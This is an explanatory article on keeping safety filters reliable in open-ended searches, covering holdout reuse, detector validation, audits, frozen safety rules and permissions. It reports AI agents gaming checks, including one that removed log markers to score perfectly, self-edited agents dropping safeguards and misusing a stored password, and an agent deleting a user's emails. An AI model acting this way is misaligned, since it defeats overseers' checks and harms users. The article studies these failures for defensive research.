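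In software, an exact test can determine whether a program exceeded a memory limit or wrote to a file outside its folder, provided the operating system records these events. Designers have to rely on people or learned models to judge whether an answer gives dangerous advice or whether somebody needed a deleted file, because those judgements depend on meaning and context, which no simple rule can assess.

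Exact tests of behaviour also have a theoretical limit. A test run shows what a program did on that run, but not what it would do with every possible input. Rice's theorem shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A verifier can still avoid missing unsafe programs by accepting only those it can prove safe, but it then blocks any safe program for which it can't find a proof.

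For some tests, only one of the two results is conclusive. If a program deletes a protected file during a test, it is unsafe, but passing a thousand tests doesn't prove it safe. With game levels, a pass can be the conclusive result. *Talakat* (Khalifa, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used an artificial player to assess levels in a search based on a constrained form of MAP-Elites. If an artificial player finishes a level, the level can be finished, but if it fails, it may just have played badly. A safety filter benefits most from tests like this, where a pass is conclusive.

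Designers can sometimes enforce a property instead of testing for it. In the map experiments, combining two parents could leave a child with too many or too few bases, so the search added or removed bases at random until the number was allowed. This kept maps that a test would have rejected. Liapis and colleagues saw no straightforward way to repair broken paths, however.

### Proteins that a predictor overrates

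When nobody can write an exact test, a designer can try to keep the search where the learned model is reliable. Researchers have studied this approach in protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists use glowing proteins, called fluorescent proteins, as markers. Making and measuring variants in a laboratory to find brighter ones is slow and expensive. A learned predictor can estimate brightness from the amino acid sequence, so a search can try thousands of sequences on a computer.

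Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, warn that a search for the highest prediction can end up far from the training data, where predictions are unreliable, and may then propose sequences that wouldn't fold into a working protein. They cite the fooling images as an example of such prediction errors. As in the image experiments, the search rewards a high prediction rather than novelty, so this work is better evidence about remedies than about drift.

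Their remedy adds a generative model, which estimates how likely a sequence is to occur among the known ones. The search then draws sequences according to

p(x | S) = P(S | x) · p(x) / P(S)

Here S is the event that the brightness exceeds a target, P(S | x) is the predictor's estimate of the probability of S for sequence x, and p(x) is the probability of x under the generative model. P(S) is the same for every sequence, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

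Suppose the predictor gives a familiar sequence a 20% chance of reaching the target and an unfamiliar one a 90% chance, but the unfamiliar one is 1,000 times less likely under the generative model. Multiplying each chance by the sequence's relative likelihood gives weights of 0.2 and 0.0009, so the search is about 220 times as likely to draw the familiar sequence.

Very bright sequences are rare, so the method raises its target gradually:

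1. Train a generative model on the known sequences, and make a copy to use as the search model.
2. Draw sequences from the search model, and use the predictor to estimate each one's chance of exceeding the current target.
3. Multiply that chance by p(x) / q(x), where q(x) is the sequence's probability under the search model.
4. Retrain the search model on the sequences with these weights, raise the target if the new samples allow it, and repeat from step 2.

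The ratio in step 3 keeps the search close to the data. If the search model becomes 100 times as likely as the original to produce a sequence, that sequence's weight falls by a factor of 100.

Brookes and colleagues compared eight methods in a simulation based on real fluorescence data. They trained the predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth of the dataset, and each sampling method could try 10,000 new ones. The three methods with no model of the known sequences ended up at sequences for which the predictor was unreliable. Their new method reached the highest simulated brightness. But the "true" brightness of the new sequences came from another statistical model, not laboratory measurements, so the result doesn't show how real proteins would perform.

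One of the three unsuccessful methods was the researchers' own earlier one. In *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018), Brookes and Listgarten argued against tying a search to its initial data, because this "may unnecessarily restrict the design space". They thought their method beat a rival partly because theirs didn't retain old samples. By 2019, they recommended the method only when the predictor is known to be unbiased. Both positions make sense, because a search that stays near the data loses more when the predictor is reliable far from the data than when it isn't. But a designer who has no measurements from far away can't easily tell whether the predictor is reliable there.

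Brookes and colleagues also explain why small steps aren't enough to keep a search near its original data. An earlier method for designing DNA replaced only a few of its training sequences at a time, which kept the search close if it didn't run too long, but they point out that it is unclear when to stop. If each generation can change one position in a chain of 200, every position could be different after 200 generations. An open-ended search therefore needs a limit measured from the original data, but a fixed limit also stops it from being fully open-ended.

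### Predictors that assume the worst

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, changed the predictor instead of the search. Their aim was a model that doesn't overestimate designs unlike its training data. During training, they start from known designs and take 50 small steps in whichever direction raises the prediction most. They treat the resulting designs as probably overrated, and train the model to minimize

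½ · (average squared error on real data) + α · (average prediction for the overrated designs − average prediction for real designs)

The first term keeps the predictions accurate on the real data. The second lowers predictions for designs that a search would likely find, and α sets how strongly. This resembles retraining an image classifier on fooling images, but it happens throughout the original training and doesn't require measuring the new designs.

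Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, including proteins, robot bodies and superconducting materials. It performed best on four of them, and its overall performance was 1.16 times that of the best earlier method.

The protection covers only a limited distance from the data. The final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where training has lowered the predictions. A search with no step limit could leave that region. Increasing α doesn't solve the problem, because if α is too large, the search can't move away from the known designs.

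A safety filter could use the same idea by assuming that unfamiliar candidates are risky. Its designers would also have to choose how cautious to make it. Researchers are still studying when design from a fixed dataset can work, for example in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026).

### The price of blocking the unfamiliar

In the constructed example, 100 of the 5,000 novel candidates were unsafe, and the filter missed 20 of those. That 20% miss rate was an average, and the rate would probably be higher for candidates further from the training data. Suppose 2,000 of the novel candidates are fairly close to the training data, 2,000 are further away and 1,000 are very far, with 2% unsafe in each group. If the filter misses 5%, 15% and 60% of the unsafe candidates in these groups, it misses 2, 6 and 12 of them, which is still 20 in total.

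Now add a rule that blocks candidates beyond a certain distance, and assume that the original filter raises no false alarms.

| Novel candidates blocked for being unfamiliar | Unsafe ones that pass | Safe ones that pass | Safe candidates per unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4,900 | 245 |
| The farthest 1,000 | 8 | 3,920 | 490 |
| The farthest 3,000 | 2 | 1,960 | 980 |
| All 5,000 | 0 | 0 | – |

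Blocking the farthest 1,000 candidates prevents 12 misses but also rejects 980 safe candidates, or about 82 for each miss prevented. Blocking the next 2,000 rejects about 327 safe candidates for each miss prevented, and blocking the last 2,000 rejects 980. A moderate limit may therefore be worthwhile, but a strict one rejects many safe candidates to prevent a few misses.

Blocking the farthest candidates improves the ratio of safe to unsafe ones only if distance predicts the filter's errors. If the miss rate is 20% at every distance, blocking the farthest 1,000 leaves 16 missed unsafe candidates and 3,920 safe ones. That is still 245 safe candidates per unsafe one, so the rule only reduces the search's output. Fomin's tests on malicious prompts are a reason for caution, because some unfamiliar datasets lowered accuracy far more than others.

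Even a moderate limit can come to block a large share of proposals during a novelty search. Unless the search records blocked candidates, it keeps treating the region beyond the limit as new and proposes more candidates there. In the example, 10% of all proposals lie in the farthest group. If that share grew to 50%, the filter would block half of all proposals.

Designers can also have people review unfamiliar candidates instead of blocking them all. Reviewing the farthest 1,000 at five minutes each would take about 83 hours. If the reviewers judged correctly, they would block the 20 unsafe candidates and pass the 980 safe ones. Designers could add these labels to the filter's training data, so that similar candidates would be more familiar in future.

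### Judging what is unfamiliar

A filter that blocks unfamiliar candidates must first recognise them, and it usually relies on another learned model to do so. Brookes and colleagues acknowledge that some generative models also behave unreliably, though they saw no sign of this in their protein experiments.

A filter can give the wrong answer even if it estimates probability perfectly. Suppose it describes each input by 100 independent numbers, and in safe examples each number follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical safe example then lies about 10 units (√100) from the point where every number is zero, and two safe examples lie about 14 units (√200) apart.

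An input exactly at zero is unlike any of the safe examples, just as the average of a thousand photographs is a blur that looks like none of them. Yet its probability density is about 5 × 10²¹ times that of a typical safe example, and it is closer to typical safe examples than they are to one another. Filters that accept any input with a high density, or any input close to their training data, would therefore accept it. A filter that requires inputs to be about 10 units from zero, where typical safe examples lie, would block it, but its designers would need to know that distance from zero matters.

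An unsafe candidate can also closely resemble a safe one. On a large map, one new obstacle can block the only path between two bases. The map is then unplayable, but a filter that compared tiles would treat it as familiar because only 1 of its 256 tiles changed. The exact test for connections would reject it.

Finally, a search can find errors in the unfamiliarity check as well as in the original filter. Borji's adapted attack found such errors in a distance-based detector. A novelty search doesn't deliberately adapt to the check, but its archive still keeps whatever passes both the check and the filter.

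An imperfect second check can still reduce misses. Suppose an unfamiliarity check missed 38.2% of the 100 unsafe novel candidates, the same share as the best detector in *OpenEvoShield*. If its errors were independent of the original filter's, about 8 candidates would pass both checks, compared with 20 that would pass the original filter alone. More would pass both if the two filters had learned from the same examples and tended to make the same mistakes.

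## Keeping the filter out of the search's reach

Adding a second filter gives the search another set of errors to find. Designers can instead move the filter so that the search gets less information about it or can't edit it. They can also limit what every candidate can do, whether or not a filter flags it as unsafe. These remedies don't change the filter's accuracy.

### Withholding feedback

A score from 0 to 1, rounded to two decimal places, has 101 possible values, so each score carries at most 6.7 bits of information. A pass/fail gate gives at most one bit per answer. Over 10,000 proposals, the score gives up to about 67,000 bits and the gate up to 10,000. A single pass/fail verdict on the finished archive gives at most one bit for the whole run.

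The evidence that less feedback is safer is mostly indirect. Rainbow Teaming overfitted to Llama Guard when it used the guard model's output as a score, but that experiment had no version that used Llama Guard only as a gate or a final check.

A final check also has a serious drawback, because unsafe candidates can have children before it runs. In the constructed example, the filter missed 21 of 200 unsafe candidates. With a gate, only those 21 have children, and about 101 unsafe children pass. With a final check, the other 179 also have children. If each has ten, 80% of them unsafe, and the filter misses 5% of the unsafe ones, another 72 pass the final check.

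It therefore makes sense to keep one filter in the loop and hold back a different one. The search has had no chance to adapt to the held-back filter, so that filter can show how many unsafe candidates the first one missed. But it has to work differently from the first, or it will make the same mistakes. The agent that removed its log markers showed that hiding a filter's code isn't enough either.

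### How a hidden test wears out

A held-back test loses its value as people use it to make decisions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with random data. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss. They used half the records for training and set the other half aside for testing (the holdout).

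A simulated analyst looked for variables that seemed to predict the label and kept those whose correlation with it had the same sign in the training data and the holdout. A classifier built from the 500 strongest appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both, but its true accuracy was 50%. Each check against the holdout had favoured variables that happened to match its labels, and the combined effect of 500 small chance matches inflated the measured accuracy.

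The same paper gives a bound on how much earlier answers can raise the chance of a misleading result. If those answers could have come out in 2ᵏ different ways, the next candidate could be different for each one, and that chance can rise by a factor of up to 2ᵏ. For example, if a bad candidate chosen in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of passing by luck, the bound after ten pass/fail answers is about one in a thousand.

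Rare failures reveal less. A hundred pass/fail answers can come out in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, but in only 5,051 ways if at most two of them are failures. Dwork and colleagues use this in Thresholdout, a procedure that stands between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The analyst submits a measurement, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout compares its value on the training data with its value on the holdout.
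3. If the two are close, it returns the training value, which tells the analyst only that they agree.
4. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout value with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result. In a second experiment, where 20 of the 10,000 numbers were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiments used less noise than the proof requires, and the reported accuracy could be off by about four percentage points.

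The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of overfitted proposals it can handle grows only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) attributes this limit to the information that leaks with each overfitted proposal. An endless search will use up any holdout of fixed size, so its designers have to keep collecting new test data.

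*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured a similar effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. Each generation produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

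Some of the gap comes from choosing the best of several noisy measurements, even if the test is new. Suppose a rewrite really lowers accuracy by 5 points, measured with a standard error of 5 points. The rewrite will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement is, on average, 7.6 points too high.

GEPA, a prompt optimizer, also overstated its gains. With 16 validation questions, it reported a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task, but the real gain was 19.2. On arithmetic, it reported a gain of 6.2 points when performance had fallen by 0.9 points.

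Scoring only the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-question loop already used. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't improve complete runs.

These experiments measured task accuracy, and the theory assumes that the test is a random sample. A classifier with fixed weights isn't a random sample, so the guarantees don't directly apply to it. Still, its answers can reveal its blind spots, and repeated use gives the search more chances to find them.

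### Restarting until a run passes

A check at the end of a run doesn't influence the search during that run. But if the designers discard a run that fails the check and start another, they are using the check to select among runs.

The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that validating against a check is much safer than training against it. In its example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned AI, meaning one that does what its designers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 AIs, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If designers train against the test instead, the post's plausible guess is that the chance stays at about 10%, because a small change could turn a detectable failure into an undetectable one, though the outcome depends on how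 training proceeds.

If every run is an independent draw with the same 10% chance of producing an aligned AI, restarting until one passes leaves the chance that it is aligned at 50%. Getting a pass takes 5.6 runs on average. Passing two independent tests of the same quality would raise the chance of alignment to 90%. The benefit depends on the test and on the supply of good candidates. If only 1% of AIs are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, an AI that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned.

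A commenter objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, which makes restarting riskier. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of runs are safe and a 50% chance that none are. The average is still 10%, and a pass on the first attempt still means a 50% chance of safety. But designers who restart until something passes will eventually get a pass even when no run can be safe, so the chance that the passing run is safe falls to 35%. If the pass comes after ten failed runs, the chance is only 19%, so designers should report the number of failed attempts along with the pass.

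If designers also study each failure and change the next run to avoid it, the test is fully back in the loop. They may have good reason to do this, since a failure can reveal a real flaw, but they then need a new test to find out whether they fixed the flaw or only hid it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back for testing, and that the choice also affects the cost of retraining.

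Signals can also leak into a loop by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how, during the training of some recent OpenAI models, graders that influenced the reward had access to the models' chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning that developers monitor for signs of bad behaviour. The review discusses evidence that this didn't make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

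### Auditing a random sample

People can audit an archive by checking a random sample themselves. If a share p of the archive is unsafe, the chance of finding at least one unsafe candidate among k is approximately

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of the archive is unsafe, a random sample of 300 candidates has a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe candidate. So if all 300 are safe, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the archive is unsafe. In an archive of 10,000, that still allows about 100 unsafe candidates. Checking 300 candidates at five minutes each takes 25 hours. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks, or 250 hours.

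The limit also assumes that the auditors recognise every unsafe candidate they check. If they recognise only 80%, the limit rises to about 125 unsafe candidates. A single dangerous candidate in the archive has only a 3% chance of being sampled, so an audit gives little protection against a harm that must never happen.

Small audits inside the loop detect little. So and colleagues apply the same formula to agents that rewrite their own safety rules. If an edited agent causes harm in 5% of risky tasks, a check on four tasks has at most a 19% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance of detecting new harm that occurs in 0.8% of tasks, the check needs about 200 tasks.

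A uniform sample gives little information about the newest part of the archive, where the filter is probably least reliable if the search is moving away from its training data. If 1,000 of 10,000 candidates are new, a uniform sample of 300 contains about 30 of them. Even if all 30 are safe, up to 9% of the new candidates could still be unsafe. Sampling 150 old and 150 new candidates instead lowers that limit to about 2%.

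The estimate for the old part gets worse, because a sample of 150 with no unsafe candidates is still consistent with about 180 unsafe ones among the 9,000. The limit for the whole archive rises from about 100 to about 180. The auditors accept this weaker overall guarantee to learn more about the part they trust least.

They also have to weight the results. If they find 6 unsafe candidates among the 150 new ones sampled and none among the old ones, 2% of the sample is unsafe. But the best estimate for the archive is 4% of its 1,000 new candidates, or 40, which is 0.4% of the whole archive. Using the raw 2% would overestimate the number of unsafe candidates fivefold.

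Favouring new candidates makes sense when drift is the main concern. If the rules have changed, the oldest passes may be the least reliable, so designers should retest those first. An unsafe candidate of any age is a reason to check its parents and children too, but the auditors should leave those results out of the estimate because they didn't choose these relatives at random.

Auditors can make their own check less reliable by redrawing the sample. If 1% of an archive is unsafe, a sample of 300 contains no unsafe items about 5% of the time. After 14 samples, there is an even chance that at least one had no unsafe items, so reporting only that one would be misleading.

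### Safety rules the search can't edit

An agent can pass a safety audit without the audit revealing that it has lost a backup safeguard. So and colleagues gave agents notes containing another user's password and four overlapping rules against using it. Deleting one rule caused almost no visible harm while another good one remained. In one search, the final agent misused the password in 2.5% of runs with its original language model, but in 57.5% with a weaker one.

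Larger tests sometimes made losing the safeguard more likely. In a separate simulation of an agent cleaning up old files, a statistical gate accepted an edit only if it clearly improved task success. All six searches kept the safeguard with 20 tasks per test, but all six lost it with 40, because the safeguard slowed the agent down and the larger test could detect the small gain from removing it.

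One remedy is to restore the safety text after every edit, so the search can change only the other text. In four searches that did this, the final agents caused no harm with the original model and misused the password in 1.9% of runs with the weaker one. They also did better on ordinary tasks than agents from the other searches with free-form edits. In the clean-up simulation, freezing the most important rule protected all six searches but lowered task success by five percentage points.

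Freezing the text doesn't stop the search from writing other text that undermines it. One agent gained a tip advising against extra account checks. In three runs of GEPA, the final agents kept the password rules word for word, but two had new instructions to log in with whatever password was in the notes. Both misused passwords when run with the weaker model.

Designers can also test each edited agent with one safeguard removed at a time, and reject the agent if any of these versions is unsafe. This test protected every search in the main comparison but lowered task success by 35 percentage points in the clean-up simulation. The test checks only whether the listed safeguards still work as backups, so it missed some rules whose wording had weakened.

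### Limits that don't depend on a classifier

Restricted permissions apply to safe and unsafe candidates alike. Sheth and colleagues describe a reported incident in which the agent OpenClaw lost an instruction to ask for confirmation when it shortened its working memory. It then started deleting a user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. A mail server that required confirmation for every deletion would have enforced the rule without relying on the agent's memory.

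The best evidence for this approach comes from the permission tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which the guard blocked every unauthorized action. But a permission system can't prevent harm from actions it allows, such as sending a dangerous answer to an authorized recipient.

Isolated execution confines a candidate's effects to a test environment. The clean-up simulation by So and colleagues worked on data in memory and never ran real commands, so a bad edit couldn't delete anyone's files. But isolation ends when people release the candidate, and a simulation may differ from the environment where the candidate will be used. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term risks of open-ended search to come from this transfer from simulation to real use.

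A cap on the archive's growth limits the number of misses and gives people time to check new entries. At five minutes per candidate, ten reviewers can check 960 in an eight-hour day. A cap on distance from known safe candidates limits drift but has the same drawbacks as blocking unfamiliar candidates.

People can also approve every candidate before release. This is slow, and candidates may become too complex for reviewers to judge. Sheth and colleagues suggest that monitors that use little compute could screen everything and send suspicious cases to more capable monitors. That saves time, but a learned filter again determines which cases get reviewed, and reviewers won't see the ones it misses.

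### Which proposals have been tested

Neither Ecoffet and colleagues nor Sheth and colleagues tested their proposals. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest five main lines of work:

- People, or a model of their preferences, could help choose parents; earlier experiments found that human choices made novelty search more efficient, but didn't test safety.
- Researchers could run the selective discovery benchmark, which forbids evaluating dangerous candidates.
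- They could develop candidates in a simple simulation and test them in a more accurate one before using them in the real world.
- They could restart a search several times from the same point to see how predictable its results are.
- They could develop automatic ways to explain how new kinds of agents work.

Sheth and colleagues propose these measures:

- People could monitor the search and decide which candidates it may build on.
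- Automated overseers could change along with the search, much as retraining updates a classifier.
- Exploration could stay near known safe behaviour, an idea that Brookes and colleagues tested for prediction errors in simulated protein design.
- Budgets could limit how new or complex each candidate may be.
- Fixed principles could rule out some behaviour in every situation.
- Sandboxes and limits on real-world actions could contain mistakes while better checks are developed.
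- Designers could keep updating the system's safety training and benchmarks as it changes.
- Red teams could attack the whole process, whereas Rainbow Teaming attacked fixed models.

The table compares the main remedies by whether they address the volume of proposals, drift towards unfamiliar candidates, or inheritance from missed ones.

| Remedy | Addresses | Best evidence | Cost or main weakness |
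|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on misses | Drift | Median confidence in fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7% on ImageNet, but 15 rounds failed on digits | Correct labels, more false alarms |
| Ensemble of filters | Drift | Three image networks still gave fooling images a median confidence of 65.2% | Running several models, which may share errors |
| Fine-tuning the target, then searching again | Drift | Attack success fell from 92% to 39% in a new search | Repeated searches and training |
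| Comparing answers instead of scoring them | Drift | Rainbow Teaming found more successful prompts by GPT-4's labels | Several judge calls per comparison |
| Training a judge on known tricks | Drift | A judge accepted ten empty answers only 0.1% of the time | Extra training data, unknown tricks remain |
| Evidence the candidate can't edit | Inheritance | An agent got a perfect score by removing log markers, which shows the need but doesn't test the remedy | Separate monitoring |
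| Safety as an objective | Inheritance | Two of three AgentBreeder runs gained over 40 points for safety | Possible loss of capability, blanket refusals |
| Refreshed scores | Inheritance | Unsafe selections fell from 22 to 0 of 48 on the original tests | More test runs |
| Fallback to a program that passes current tests | Inheritance | None of 288 final programs was unsafe | Smaller savings, possible pauses |
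| Exact tests | Volume, drift and inheritance | Searches found varied maps that were all verifiably playable | Only some harms have exact tests |
| Blocking the unfamiliar | Drift | Staying near known sequences gave the best results in simulated protein design | Fewer new discoveries |
| Check held back until the end | Inheritance | A constructed example gives a 50% chance of alignment, compared with 10% when training against the test | Unsafe candidates have children, failed runs are wasted |
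| Limited answers from a hidden test | Volume of queries | Thresholdout prevented overfitting in simulated data | New test data when the budget runs out |
| Random audit | All three, by detecting misses | Sampling theory, with 95% confidence of at most 1% unsafe after 300 clean checks | 25 hours, rare dangers remain |
| Frozen safety text | Inheritance | Four searches ended with no harm under the original model | New text can undermine the rules |
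| Restricted permissions and isolation | All three, by limiting harm | A guard left none of 288 programs unsafe | Less useful work, gaps in the limits |
| Cap on growth or distance | Volume or drift | No direct test in open-ended search | Slower or narrower search |
| Human approval before release | All three, at release | No direct test in open-ended search | Review time, human error |
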